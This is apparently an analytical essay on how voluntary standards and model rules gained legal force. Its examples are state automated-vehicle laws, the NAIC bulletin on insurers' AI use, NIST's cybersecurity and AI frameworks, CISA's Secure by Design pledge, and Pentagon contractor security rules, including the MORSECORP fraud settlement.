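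SAE's vocabulary has spread into state law. Texas used to define an automated driving system in its own words, as one that needs no human supervision and handles its own failures. Read strictly, that excluded Level 3. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, replaced those words with a reference to Levels 3 to 5 in the April 2021 edition of J3016. The Arizona Legislature's *Operation of autonomous vehicles* uses SAE terms such as "dynamic driving task" and "minimal risk condition" (a safe stop when a trip cannot continue). The Uniform Act adapts the same definitions.

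SAE deserves most of the credit for this convergence. NHTSA has used SAE's levels in its guidance since 2016, which surely helped, but Texas cites SAE directly and the Uniform Act borrowed from the same standard. The agreement is incomplete, since Arizona and California regulate "autonomous" vehicles and Texas regulates "automated motor vehicles", while SAE avoids the term "automated vehicle" as ambiguous. Texas cites the 2021 edition of the standard, so its law is tied to that wording even if SAE changes it.

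### Arizona, Texas and California

The three states below use much the same technical language but set very different requirements for a company that wants to carry paying passengers without a driver.

| | Arizona | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | None; the company files a statement and a plan for police | Authorisation, which the state must grant to a complete application | Separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment |
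| Evidence of safety | The company's own statement | The company's own statement | Test mileage and a safety case that the state evaluates |
| Insurance | As state law requires of vehicles | Usual minimum cover, with ride-hailing rules for robotaxis | Proof that the company can pay damages |
| Regular reports | Minimal | No regular mileage or performance reports | Crashes, mileage, system failures, immobilised cars and more |
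| Grounds for the vehicle agency to stop operations | Missing documents | Missing documents, or danger to the public after notice and time to correct it | Unreasonable risk or imminent hazard, among others |

Arizona started with executive orders in 2015 and 2018 and put much of the 2018 order into statute in 2021, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. A company acknowledges in writing that its vehicle meets federal rules and the state's registration and insurance requirements, can obey traffic law, and can reach a safe stop if the system fails. The Goldwater Institute, a free-market group that favours this approach, calls the reporting requirements minimal and counts 13 companies that have obtained permission to test and operate.

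Texas now requires almost the same list, plus a recording device. Before the 2025 law, companies needed no state authorisation. Carrying passengers or goods commercially in a driverless vehicle without authorisation is now a criminal offence, and each day counts as a separate offence. But the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve a complete application, and the authorisation never expires. The DMV announced in June that enforcement had begun and that the public could submit complaints online (*Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements*, 2026).

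California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), by contrast, adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that require a company to complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy cars commercially. For heavy trucks, the requirement is 500,000 miles at each stage, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also submit a safety case, a document that argues from evidence that the vehicle is safe and addresses at least 14 areas chosen by the DMV. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) contrasts this requirement with NHTSA's voluntary self-assessments. The DMV will evaluate the safety cases and may bring in outside technical experts.

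Texas's law has become more like Arizona's, while California's has become less like either. Companies that operate in both Arizona and Texas had a motive to seek similar statutes, but the similarity does not prove that they did.

### Who can take the cars off the road

On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Two recent incidents led to the decision, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles forming a blockade on Interstate 280. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the construction-zone incident came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo pointed out that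 nobody was hurt and no car collided with anything. Before its cars can return to the freeways, the company must supply evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

The California DMV could ban Waymo from freeways because the company needs the agency's permits. According to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), the DMV restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, but the cars could still serve city streets.

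If the same incidents had happened in Austin, the Texas department would have had to follow a longer procedure. It would first have to determine that a vehicle was unsafe and had caused, or was likely to cause, serious bodily injury. It would then send Waymo a notice with its evidence and allow a reasonable period for correction. The department could restrict or suspend the authorisation only if Waymo failed to correct the problem and certify the correction. Waymo could then ask for a review and a hearing, and the restriction would lapse if the hearing did not take place within 60 days. Except in cases of missing documents, the statute gives the department no other way to restrict an authorised operator. Texas also bars cities from regulating automated vehicles, whereas in California local emergency officials can order companies to clear an area, and the companies must direct their cars to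 leave within two minutes.

Arizona's statute lets the transport department send a cease-and-desist letter when a company has not filed its documents, but it has no equivalent of California's safety order. A governor can also intervene, as Arizona's did in March 2018, when he suspended Uber's testing in the state after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe. The legislature put the state's permissive approach into law three years later.

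Waymo's response to the California order went beyond what any state required. The company paused freeway driving in all five of the operating areas, out of 13, where it had allowed it, including Phoenix, Austin and Miami, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Waymo described the pause outside California as a chance to evaluate its performance. The timing suggests that California's order prompted it, though the company had also paused freeway service in several cities on its own in May. For a time, Waymo's freeway practice was the same across states, even though the other states had not changed their laws. Outside California, Waymo can end the pause when it chooses.

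Canada divides authority in a similar way. The federal government regulates vehicle safety, and the provinces control licensing, traffic law and insurance. The Canadian Council of Motor Transport Administrators, which brings the responsible officials together, published guidelines in 2018 to help provinces handle testing and deployment consistently. The provinces still differ, as Ontario has allowed approved tests under a pilot programme since 2016, while British Columbia has banned Level 3, 4 and 5 driving on its roads since 2024. British Columbia defines its ban by SAE's levels, so in Canada too, shared terminology has not led to uniform rules. The National Academies' *Developing the Autonomous Vehicle Action Plan*, part of American work on harmonisation, drew on discussions with Ontario and the Canadian council.

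### The insurance commissioners' bulletin

Insurers use AI to set prices, market policies, decide whom to cover, handle claims and detect fraud. If a model wrongly denies claims or charges some groups more without good reason, the insurer may be breaking state insurance law, which the state's insurance commissioner enforces. On 4 December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the states' chief insurance regulators work together, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. Regulators from 15 states drafted it and released three versions for comment that year, according to *In the Big Top Spotlight*, an account by the law firm Carlton Fields.

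A bulletin is a notice from a regulator to the companies it supervises, not a statute or regulation. The law firm McDermott (2024) describes the NAIC's model bulletin as a reminder that decisions about consumers must comply with existing insurance law even when an AI system makes or supports them. PropertyCasualty360's *NAIC Model Bulletin* (2024) names the laws on unfair trade practices and unfair discrimination in particular.

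The bulletin also describes how regulators expect insurers to stay within the law, mainly by keeping a written programme for AI systems. According to Quarles' *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin* (2025), the programme should cover governance, notice to consumers, risk management and internal controls, and the management of vendors, since many insurers buy their models from others. Insurers should also be ready for regulators' questions. They write and run the programme themselves, without outside certification.

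An insurer that refused to write such a programme would not break a law by refusing, but it would still have to show a regulator that its decisions were lawful. Insurance departments can already inspect insurers through market conduct examinations, which review how an insurer treats its customers. Delaware's version of the bulletin restates the department's authority to demand documents on AI systems during these examinations (InsureReinsure, 2025). The bulletin is therefore soft law in which an agency tells companies how it means to use its hard-law powers, whereas NHTSA's self-assessments have no such link to hard-law powers.

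By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to NAIC's (2026) adoption map. Most acted quickly. Twenty-one adopted it in 2024, three more did by March 2025, and Hawaii followed in December 2025. The map lists California, Colorado, New York and Texas separately because they have their own rules or guidance. It puts the other 22 states, including Arizona, in neither group. The count of states overstates the bulletin's reach, because none of the four most populous states, which hold about a third of the country's people, has adopted it.

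Colorado has a binding regulation that InsureReinsure's *NAIC Model Bulletin on the Use of AI Systems by Insurers* (2024) describes as more prescriptive than the bulletin. It took effect for life insurers in November 2023, and the state has since extended it to car and health insurers. New York's 2024 circular letter and the older bulletins in California and Texas are closer to guidance.

The adopted texts are very similar. The law firm Quarles judged that the 24 jurisdictions which had acted by March 2025 did so "with little to no material changes", though NAIC states that its map does not assess whether each version contains every element of the model. Some differences matter in practice. Connecticut, for example, asks insurers domiciled there for a yearly certification about their use of AI, which the model does not require. Even so, the states' texts on insurers' use of AI are far more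 alike than their rules on driverless cars.

There is very little evidence on whether the bulletin has changed what insurers do. Holland & Knight (2025) saw no significant enforcement in the adopting states as of May 2025, about 17 months after NAIC approved the bulletin. NAIC has since worked on standard questions for examiners to ask insurers about their AI systems, with trials planned in volunteer states. Examination results could show whether the written programmes affect decisions on prices and claims. Without them, a regulator can at best count programmes, and Krawiec's warning about cosmetic compliance applies directly. Comparing adopting states with the rest would probably understate the bulletin's influence, because insurers in non-adopting states often belong to national groups that also operate in adopting ones.

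### Why regulators signed and legislatures did not

Procedure explains part of the difference between the two codes. A commissioner can issue a bulletin by signing it, but the Uniform Act needs a bill, hearings, votes and a governor's approval. Still, legislatures do adopt outside drafts, such as the Uniform Commercial Code and the act on athletes' agents. Executives who can act alone also do not always follow a model. Arizona's governor set the state's policy on automated vehicles by executive order and wrote it to suit Arizona.

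Insurance commissioners may also have adopted the text because their own association wrote it. Motor-vehicle administrators also wrote their own guidelines, through AAMVA, but California's motor-vehicle department now evaluates safety cases while its Texas counterpart must approve any complete application. Administrators who agree with each other can still be bound by different statutes. The Uniform Law Commission is not entirely an outsider to the legislatures either, since its members include sitting legislators.

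What each text required of adopters seems to matter more. Insurance commissioners could already punish unfair discrimination under state statutes, which were similar because most states had long before enacted versions of an NAIC model law on unfair trade practices. Commissioners needed only to explain how those statutes apply to AI. The Uniform Act would have changed who counts as a driver and how cars are registered, in vehicle codes that had much less in common. Its drafters remarked that the last national model vehicle code, published in 2000, illustrated divergence as well as agreement.

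The bulletin was easy to adopt partly because it added little to what the law already required, so adoption by itself is weak evidence that conduct changed. By contrast, a state that enacted the Uniform Act would have had to build a new registration process, and the results would have been visible.

Timing also worked against the Uniform Act. Many states had already legislated by 2019, according to its comments, and a state with a working statute had little reason to replace it. The insurance bulletin came out when few states had acted. California, Colorado and Texas, three of the four states that NAIC lists separately, already had their own rules or guidance by then and kept them. Two codes are too few to separate the effect of timing from the other causes.

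Nearly every state that will adopt the bulletin may already have done so. Only Hawaii has adopted it since March 2025, although a commissioner can do so with almost no effort. Federal pressure against state AI laws cannot explain the slowdown, because the executive order that began the current campaign came on 11 December 2025, the day after Hawaii's adoption.

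## The NIST Cybersecurity Framework and its AI counterpart

Insurance commissioners could back their bulletin with examinations and existing law, but NIST has no inspectors and supervises no industry. When it published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014, organizations had no reason to adopt it except its usefulness. Presidents, regulators and state legislatures have since attached consequences to it. NIST took much the same approach to AI in 2023, but states have given that framework less legal support, and Colorado withdrew its support before that support took effect.

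### Why a standards agency wrote the framework

Private companies own most of the power grids, pipelines, banks and other services that the US government classes as critical infrastructure. In 2012 the Senate twice failed to advance a bill on their cybersecurity, although its sponsors had already replaced mandatory standards with voluntary ones. President Barack Obama instead issued Executive Order 13636 in February 2013. It told NIST to lead the development of a voluntary framework, and NIST published version 1.0 a year later. NIST described it as a set of existing standards, guidelines and practices, so companies could keep much of what they already did.

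NIST's lack of power probably made the work easier, because companies could discuss their weaknesses with an agency that could not fine them. In December 2014 Congress wrote NIST's role into the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, which calls for voluntary standards. NIST revised the framework in 2018 and again in February 2024, after two years of consultation, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NIST debuts the finalized update to its Cybersecurity Framework* (2024). Version 2.0 is for organisations of every kind, whereas version 1.0 concentrated on critical infrastructure.

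### How a small hospital would use it

The framework lists outcomes under broad functions and leaves the choice of technology to the organisation. The original five functions are to identify what needs protecting, protect it, detect attacks, respond to them and recover afterwards. Version 2.0 added a sixth, govern, which covers who is responsible for security and how much risk the organisation accepts. The functions are divided into categories, which together contain about a hundred specific outcomes, with references to technical standards that show how to achieve them.

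Four tiers describe how an organisation manages its risks. At the lowest, "partial", staff deal with problems informally as they arise. The next two are "risk informed" and "repeatable". At the highest, "adaptive", the organisation adjusts its defences as threats change.

A profile records which outcomes an organisation achieves now and which it wants to achieve. Part of a profile for a hospital with 40 beds and three IT staff might look like this.

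| Function | Outcome | Current profile | Target for next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Suppliers meet security terms | No terms in contracts | Terms for every supplier with remote access |
| Identify | The hospital knows what devices it has | List of office computers only | List includes infusion pumps and scanners |
| Protect | Users prove who they are | Password | Password and a code for remote access |
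| Detect | Someone watches the network | Weekdays, office hours | Outside firm, day and night |
| Respond | Staff have a workable plan | Written, never rehearsed | Two rehearsals a year |
| Recover | The hospital can restore its data | Nightly backup on the same network | Offline backup, tested every quarter |

The hospital would then rank the gaps by risk and cost. It might start with the backups, because ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays, could also lock a backup on the same network. The finished plan also gives the IT staff a proposal that the board can understand and fund.

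The hospital could truthfully say it uses the framework as soon as it has filled in the "current" column. The framework sets no minimum, and a neighbouring hospital could choose much lower targets. Two users therefore share a vocabulary but may have very different levels of security, so the number of users is a poor measure of how well they protect themselves.

### How the voluntary text gained force

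In May 2017, President Trump's Executive Order 13800 made the framework compulsory for federal agencies and gave each one 90 days to submit a risk report with a plan for implementing the framework. NIST notes that it remained voluntary for private companies. By May 2018, a year after the order, the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had assessed 96 agencies and judged 71 of them to be at risk or high risk, partly because they had not adopted elements of the framework. These figures come from *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

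Regulators have mostly borrowed from the framework without ordering companies to use it. New York's 2017 cybersecurity regulation for banks and insurers requires programmes whose core functions closely match NIST's original five. A January 2021 federal law tells the health department that, when it sets fines for breaches of health-data rules, it must consider whether an organisation had followed recognised security practices for the previous 12 months. NIST's framework qualifies, so the hospital in the example would have a reason to keep dated records of its work. In finance, an industry council wrote a profile that links the five functions to existing regulations, and has sought regulators' recognition for it. Treasury officials told GAO that financial firms were unlikely to implement the framework unless regulators required it.

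The government stopped relying on voluntary compliance for pipeline cybersecurity after a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 led to fuel shortages in several states. DHS issued directives that require operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents, test their defences and prepare contingency plans. It issued similar directives for railways that December.

Cyber insurers give companies another reason to act, because they commonly ask applicants about specific safeguards, such as offline backups, that also appear among the framework's outcomes. But insurers care about the safeguards themselves, which a company can have without reading the framework.

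Several states have created safe harbours, legal provisions that protect those who follow a named standard from some liability. Ohio's took effect in November 2018. A business sued in tort over a breach of personal data has a defence if it had and followed a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A large company with sensitive data must do more to qualify than a small shop, and businesses have a year to comply when NIST revises its framework. Utah and Iowa later passed similar defences. Connecticut's 2021 law protects only against punitive damages, as does a 2025 Texas law for businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

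The framework has no pass mark, so an Ohio court would have to decide after a breach whether a business's programme conformed to it. The business needs no certificate beforehand. The requirement that it follow its own programme guards against cosmetic compliance, but Krawiec's doubts about how well courts can judge such programmes still apply.

The framework has also spread abroad. NIST and GAO together list translations into nine languages, and Italy's 2015 national cybersecurity framework adopted the NIST framework's functions and categories. The NIST framework has spread a common vocabulary, but it has not made American rules uniform. In 2026 GAO reported that federal agencies had made limited progress in harmonising their cybersecurity regulations, some of which may duplicate or conflict with one another.

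### Who uses it

People had downloaded the framework about 1.6 million times by October 2021, but downloads don't show whether they used it. Federal agencies have tried to learn more about its use by asking organisations in the sectors they oversee.

| Who asked | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, 2019 | 100 small and medium-sized businesses | 63 used the framework, alone or with others |
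| Department of Energy, by 2021 | Security experts in the energy industry; the poll went to 145 people at 77 companies | 71% said they had implemented it, most of them alongside the department's own model |
| Departments of Agriculture and Health, 2020 | Too few of about 350 food and agriculture representatives | None |
| Department of Health, 2023 | Hospitals that replied to an outside firm's survey | They had adopted 70.7% of the framework |

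These figures probably overstate use, because replying was voluntary and organisations that use the framework are more likely to respond. The answers were also self-reported. The 100 businesses in CISA's survey came from eight sectors with thousands of businesses each, so GAO concluded that the survey could not show the rate of use in any sector.

Each of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors has at least one lead federal agency. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* reported that, in 2018, neither these agencies nor outside researchers had determined how widely any sector had adopted the framework. By late 2021, agencies had done so for three sectors, taken first steps in four and taken no steps in nine.

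Even the three successes provide little evidence about voluntary use. For defence contractors, the Pentagon counted contracts containing a clause that requires a related NIST standard, SP 800-171. In the government sector, agencies were reporting under a presidential order. Only the water sector involved volunteers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that 146 of 264 utilities eligible for its free assessments had adopted the framework, but the country has about 50,000 community water systems.

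Later attempts ran into the same difficulty. The Agriculture Department concluded in January 2025 that the framework's benefits in its sector were unknown because companies would not share the information. GAO closed its recommendation anyway because the department had asked for it, according to updates to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020). The Treasury had still not produced figures by February 2025 and pointed out that it cannot compel banks to answer.

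The Transportation Department went further and rejected a recommendation in GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024) to measure how widely the transport sector followed NIST's advice on ransomware. The department objected that the result would be a snapshot based on information it could not verify. GAO answered that a snapshot provides a baseline. GAO's argument is stronger, because without a baseline nobody can tell later whether practice has changed.

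### Whether it makes anyone safer

The EPA's water data are among the few that follow the same organisations over time. At their first assessment, the 146 utilities reported carrying out 38% of the activities that the agency derived from the framework. After two follow-ups, they reported 50%. GAO describes this rise of 12 percentage points as a 32% increase, which is correct in relative terms. The utilities had volunteered and received help from assessors between measurements. Nobody tracked similar utilities that did not take part, so the data cannot separate the framework's effect from that of the help or a general rise in concern about cyberattacks.

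DHS came closer to measuring safety itself by scanning the networks of organisations that sign up and counting the weaknesses that attackers are known to exploit. The average number fell between April 2022 and June 2023, and DHS attributed the improvement to practices that correspond to parts of the framework. But DHS also tells these organisations what to fix, which alone could explain the fall.

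In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims. Clients that used automated tools to give their systems secure settings were about six times less likely to have had an incident. Those clients may also have been more careful in other ways, and the study did not compare companies that used NIST's framework with companies that didn't.

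None of the federal measurements compares how often similar organisations with and without the framework suffer incidents, or what those incidents cost. The data for such a comparison are poor, since agencies do not know who uses the framework and, as GAO noted, victims' reporting of ransomware has generally been voluntary. The case for the framework therefore rests on the plausibility of its advice and on users' own accounts. All 12 organisations that GAO interviewed for its 2020 report said they had benefited, but 12 selected users are weak evidence.

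### A pledge with countable goals

CISA cannot regulate software makers, but in May 2024 it asked them for more specific commitments than the framework contains. Its Secure by Design pledge has seven goals, which The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* lists. Signers undertake to:

- expand multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password
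- reduce default passwords
- eliminate whole classes of software flaws
- get more customers to install security updates
- publish a policy for outsiders who report flaws
- publish detailed records of flaws
- give customers the data they need to investigate intrusions

Each company promised to show measurable progress within a year of signing. Outsiders can easily check some goals, such as publishing a policy on reported flaws. For others, including the goal on default passwords, CISA relied on what companies chose to publish, and each company could choose its own measure of progress.

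The pledge started with 68 companies, according to CISA, and had 248 about six months later. The security firm Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) put the number at 367 in July 2026. Far fewer companies reported progress. At the six-month point Jack Cable, who helped lead the programme, counted "maybe 15 or so" concrete reports. In 2025, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* linked to reports from only ten companies. The list left out Okta and Sophos, which had already described their progress, but even several times as many reports would have covered only a minority of signers. CISA states on the page that it "does not enforce nor verify adherence to the pledge".

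Some signers changed their products. Microsoft began requiring multi-factor authentication for administrators of its cloud service, and Snowflake, a data storage company, announced that it would block logins that use only a password. Both had other reasons to act. Microsoft had started its own security programme in November 2023, after Chinese hackers broke into US officials' email. In 2024 thieves used stolen passwords to take data from many Snowflake customers that had not turned on multi-factor authentication. The pledge may have sped up these changes, but the companies would probably have made similar ones anyway.

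CISA had planned to find a civil-society organisation to judge progress independently, and Cable refused to remove inactive companies from the list because he wanted the public to see who had reported nothing. Cable left at the end of the Biden administration, and Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who had worked with him on these plans, resigned in April 2025, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. It also reported that software executives had earlier resisted a version of the pledge with firmer commitments. The list of signers has kept growing since, but it does not show which companies have fulfilled their promises. In November 2026 Zabierek and Lord founded a nonprofit that aims, among other things, to measure the state of software security (Zabierek and Lord, 2026, *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*).

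### The AI Risk Management Framework

In January 2021, Congress passed a law directing NIST to write a voluntary framework for AI, and NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework two years later. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Like the cybersecurity framework, it breaks these into specific outcomes, 72 in all, and lets organisations draw up profiles, but unlike that framework it has no tiers.

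Suppose the hospital buys software that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under "govern", the hospital names the people responsible for the software and decides who can switch it off. Under "map", it identifies where staff will use the predictions and who could be harmed, for instance if the developer trained the software on patients much younger than the hospital's. Under "measure", it compares the alerts with later diagnoses, separately for different groups of patients. Under "manage", it acts on the results, perhaps by limiting the software to certain wards or dropping it.

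AI risks are harder to measure than cybersecurity risks. NIST acknowledges in the AI framework that the field lacks agreed and reliable ways to measure many of them. Organisations may also have less motive to use the framework. A ransomware attack can shut down a hospital, but inaccurate predictions mainly harm patients, who may never learn that software played a part. An organisation that bears little of the harm has less reason to follow voluntary advice, so a legal reward for doing so could matter more.

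### State laws that made it a defence

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 offered such a reward. It required businesses to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. They could show that care with a risk programme consistent with NIST's framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The act also gave a defence to businesses that found and corrected their own violations while following the framework or an equivalent.

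Neither provision survives. The legislature had already postponed the act to 30 June 2026 when Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the defences, and instead requires businesses to tell people about automated decisions and offer human review of adverse ones. Because the original act was replaced before it took effect, no business could use the NIST defence in Colorado.

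In *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon welcomes the change from "papering defenses through assessments and risk frameworks" to clear rules. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, objects that the rewrite removes important safety and testing requirements. Both have a point, because an official can check more easily whether an applicant received a notice than whether a risk programme works, but a business could send every notice on time without ever testing its software for discrimination. Colorado now leaves such discrimination to its older anti-discrimination laws.

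Shook, Hardy & Bacon also expects that many businesses adopted procedures to prepare for the original act and must now decide whether to keep them. If they do, the framework will have influenced their conduct through a law that never applied, but if they don't, the threat of the law was probably the main reason they adopted the procedures.

Texas still has a defence of this kind. Its AI statute, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as developing systems designed to discriminate unlawfully, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company can escape liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised framework, such as NIST's generative AI profile, a 2024 supplement to the main framework. The legislature's next regular session is in January 2027.

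The Texas statute refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, whereas the state's law on automated vehicles cites a fixed edition of SAE's standard. A federal edit to the profile would therefore change the terms of the Texas defence without a vote by the state legislature. Such edits are plausible, since the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the main framework.

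## Security conditions for government contractors

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lets each organisation choose its own targets, but the US Department of Defense makes its suppliers follow a more detailed NIST document, Special Publication 800-171, as a condition of its contracts. The department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, has no general power to regulate the computer security of machine shops, software firms or university laboratories, but it can refuse to buy from them. Thousands of suppliers accepted the condition, and for years the department largely relied on their own assurances that they met it.

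### A contract clause and a score

SP 800-171 protects controlled unclassified information, meaning sensitive information that the government cannot make public even though it is not classified, such as technical drawings for an aircraft part. The version the Pentagon uses lists 110 controls, such as encrypting files, keeping logs and locking server rooms. Since the end of 2017, a standard contract clause has required any supplier that keeps such information on its own systems to implement all 110. The supplier must also put the clause into its contracts with subcontractors that handle the information, so it binds firms that have never dealt with the Pentagon.

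At first a supplier only had to sign the contract. An interim rule then required contracting officers to check that a supplier had reported a score before giving it new work. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) notes that this rule covered only contracts awarded or extended after 30 November 2020.

A supplier starts with 110 points and subtracts 5, 3 or 1 for each missing control, depending on how much damage the gap could do. Forty-four controls are worth five points, 14 are worth three and 51 are worth one. The remaining control is a written security plan, without which the supplier cannot calculate a score. A firm that has the plan and nothing else loses 313 points and scores −203. A partly implemented control loses as many points as a missing one, except for encryption and multi-factor authentication,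 where partial implementation loses three points instead of five.

Suppose a machine shop with 30 employees makes brackets from Navy drawings and has these gaps.

| Gap | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Everyone logs in with only a password | 5 |
| Nobody scans the network for known weaknesses | 5 |
| Office staff have administrator rights they do not need | 3 |
| Accounts do not lock after repeated wrong passwords | 1 |
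| Nobody has tested the plan for responding to an attack | 1 |
| **Score** | **110 − 15 = 95** |

A shop with a respectable-looking score of 95 could still have its drawings opened by a thief with one stolen password. The score also depends on how the shop judges itself. If the owner counts a written policy on scanning as scanning, the shop reports 100.

### What happened when somebody checked

In 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the department's inspector general to find out whether contractors were protecting controlled unclassified information. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more. Seventeen had expired contracts or no such information on their own systems, which left nine to test.

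All nine contractors had security weaknesses. Two did not use multi-factor authentication on networks that held the information, and seven used it on only some workstations, although the audit's summary gives the total as seven, not nine. Seven accepted weak passwords. Six were slow to fix known vulnerabilities, and six did not protect information on removable media such as USB sticks. An administrator at one firm said that multi-factor authentication was a financial hardship for small businesses. An official at another thought that good physical security made it unnecessary. A third firm had signed the clause but did not turn on multi-factor authentication until the auditors were there.

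The auditors did not choose the nine firms at random, so the fact that all nine failed does not establish a failure rate for the other 12,000. But if half of all contractors had complied, nine firms chosen at random would all have failed only about once in 500 tries. The auditors also blamed the department because its contracting offices did not verify security before awarding contracts and did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information.

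Three years later, the inspector general looked at 10 research contractors and found all of them in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. None of this shows that contractors were lying. The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits assessors of defence contractors, has to meet the same 110 controls, and it conceded that its self-assessments had been less rigorous than the outside assessments that followed. It offered the plausible explanation that employees who run a firm's security have to report their own shortcomings to the firm's leaders. The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in outside assessment, but here it was admitting a weakness in its own assessments.

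MORSECORP, a software company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Army and Air Force contracts, probably has the widest documented gap between a reported score and a checked one. The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* sets out the facts the company admitted. In January 2021 MORSECORP reported a score of 104. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. It corrected the figure in June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena.

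Under the scoring rules, a firm that scores 104 has lost six points, so it is missing at most six controls. A firm that scores −142 has lost 252 points, so it is missing at least 56 controls, more than half of the list. The two scores are 18 months apart, but the company admitted that it had not fully implemented the controls at any time between January 2018 and February 2023.

### How a false score becomes fraud

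MORSECORP settled a case under the False Claims Act, a Civil War statute that punishes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money. An invoice can be false even if the supplier delivered exactly what it lists. Suppose the machine shop's contract with the Navy requires all 110 controls. If the shop delivers good brackets and asks for payment while knowing that it lacks several of the controls, the government can argue that it charged for something it promised but didn't supply.

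Knowledge here includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so an owner who avoids finding out can still be liable, but one who makes an honest mistake is not. The falsehood must also be material, meaning that it would matter to the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court held in Universal Health Services v. Escobar (2016) that when the government pays a claim in full despite knowing of the breach, this is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. A contractor could therefore try to defend itself by pointing to the Pentagon's long failure to check compliance. MORSECORP settled, so no court ruled on such an argument in its case.

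Under the Act, a liable contractor owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim, which in 2025 ranged from about $14,000 to $29,000. If a court put the Navy's loss at $200,000, the shop would owe $600,000 plus more than $340,000 in penalties for its 24 monthly invoices. That is a large sum for a small manufacturer to owe for breaking a promise it made voluntarily by bidding.

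The government can rarely see inside a supplier's network, so enforcement depends on insiders. The False Claims Act lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2025) reports that MORSECORP's head of security sued the company and received $851,000, or 18.5% of the settlement.

Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts the case as the ninth settlement since the Justice Department announced a drive against cybersecurity fraud in 2021, and the third based on NIST's controls. According to Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025), it was the first based on a contractor's failure to correct its score promptly. Nine settlements in less than four years is few compared with the tens of thousands of firms that hold sensitive defence information. A supplier that considered only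 the odds of enforcement might reasonably have ignored the risk, especially if it did not expect its security staff to sue.

### The certification programme

The Pentagon responded by having outsiders check suppliers' compliance. It announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 and, after complaints about cost and complexity, finished a simpler version in 2024. The programme adds few new requirements. For most suppliers of sensitive work, it tests whether they have met the security requirements already in their contracts.

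| Level | Which suppliers | What they must have | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those with routine contract information that is not meant for the public | Basic precautions | The supplier itself |
| 2 | Those with controlled unclassified information | The 110 controls of SP 800-171 | The supplier itself for some contracts; an accredited outside assessor for most |
| 3 | Those on high-priority programmes that attract sophisticated attackers | The 110 controls and some stricter ones | The government |

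At level 2, assessors read policies and technical records, interview staff and test selected measures. A certificate generally lasts three years. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025), a firm must score at least 88 points (80%) and affirm every year that it still complies. A firm with some gaps can get conditional status if it closes them within 180 days. The machine shop's 95 points are above the minimum, but it would still fail because firms can mostly postpone only controls worth one point. To pass, it would first have to introduce multi-factor authentication, scan its network and cut back administrator rights.

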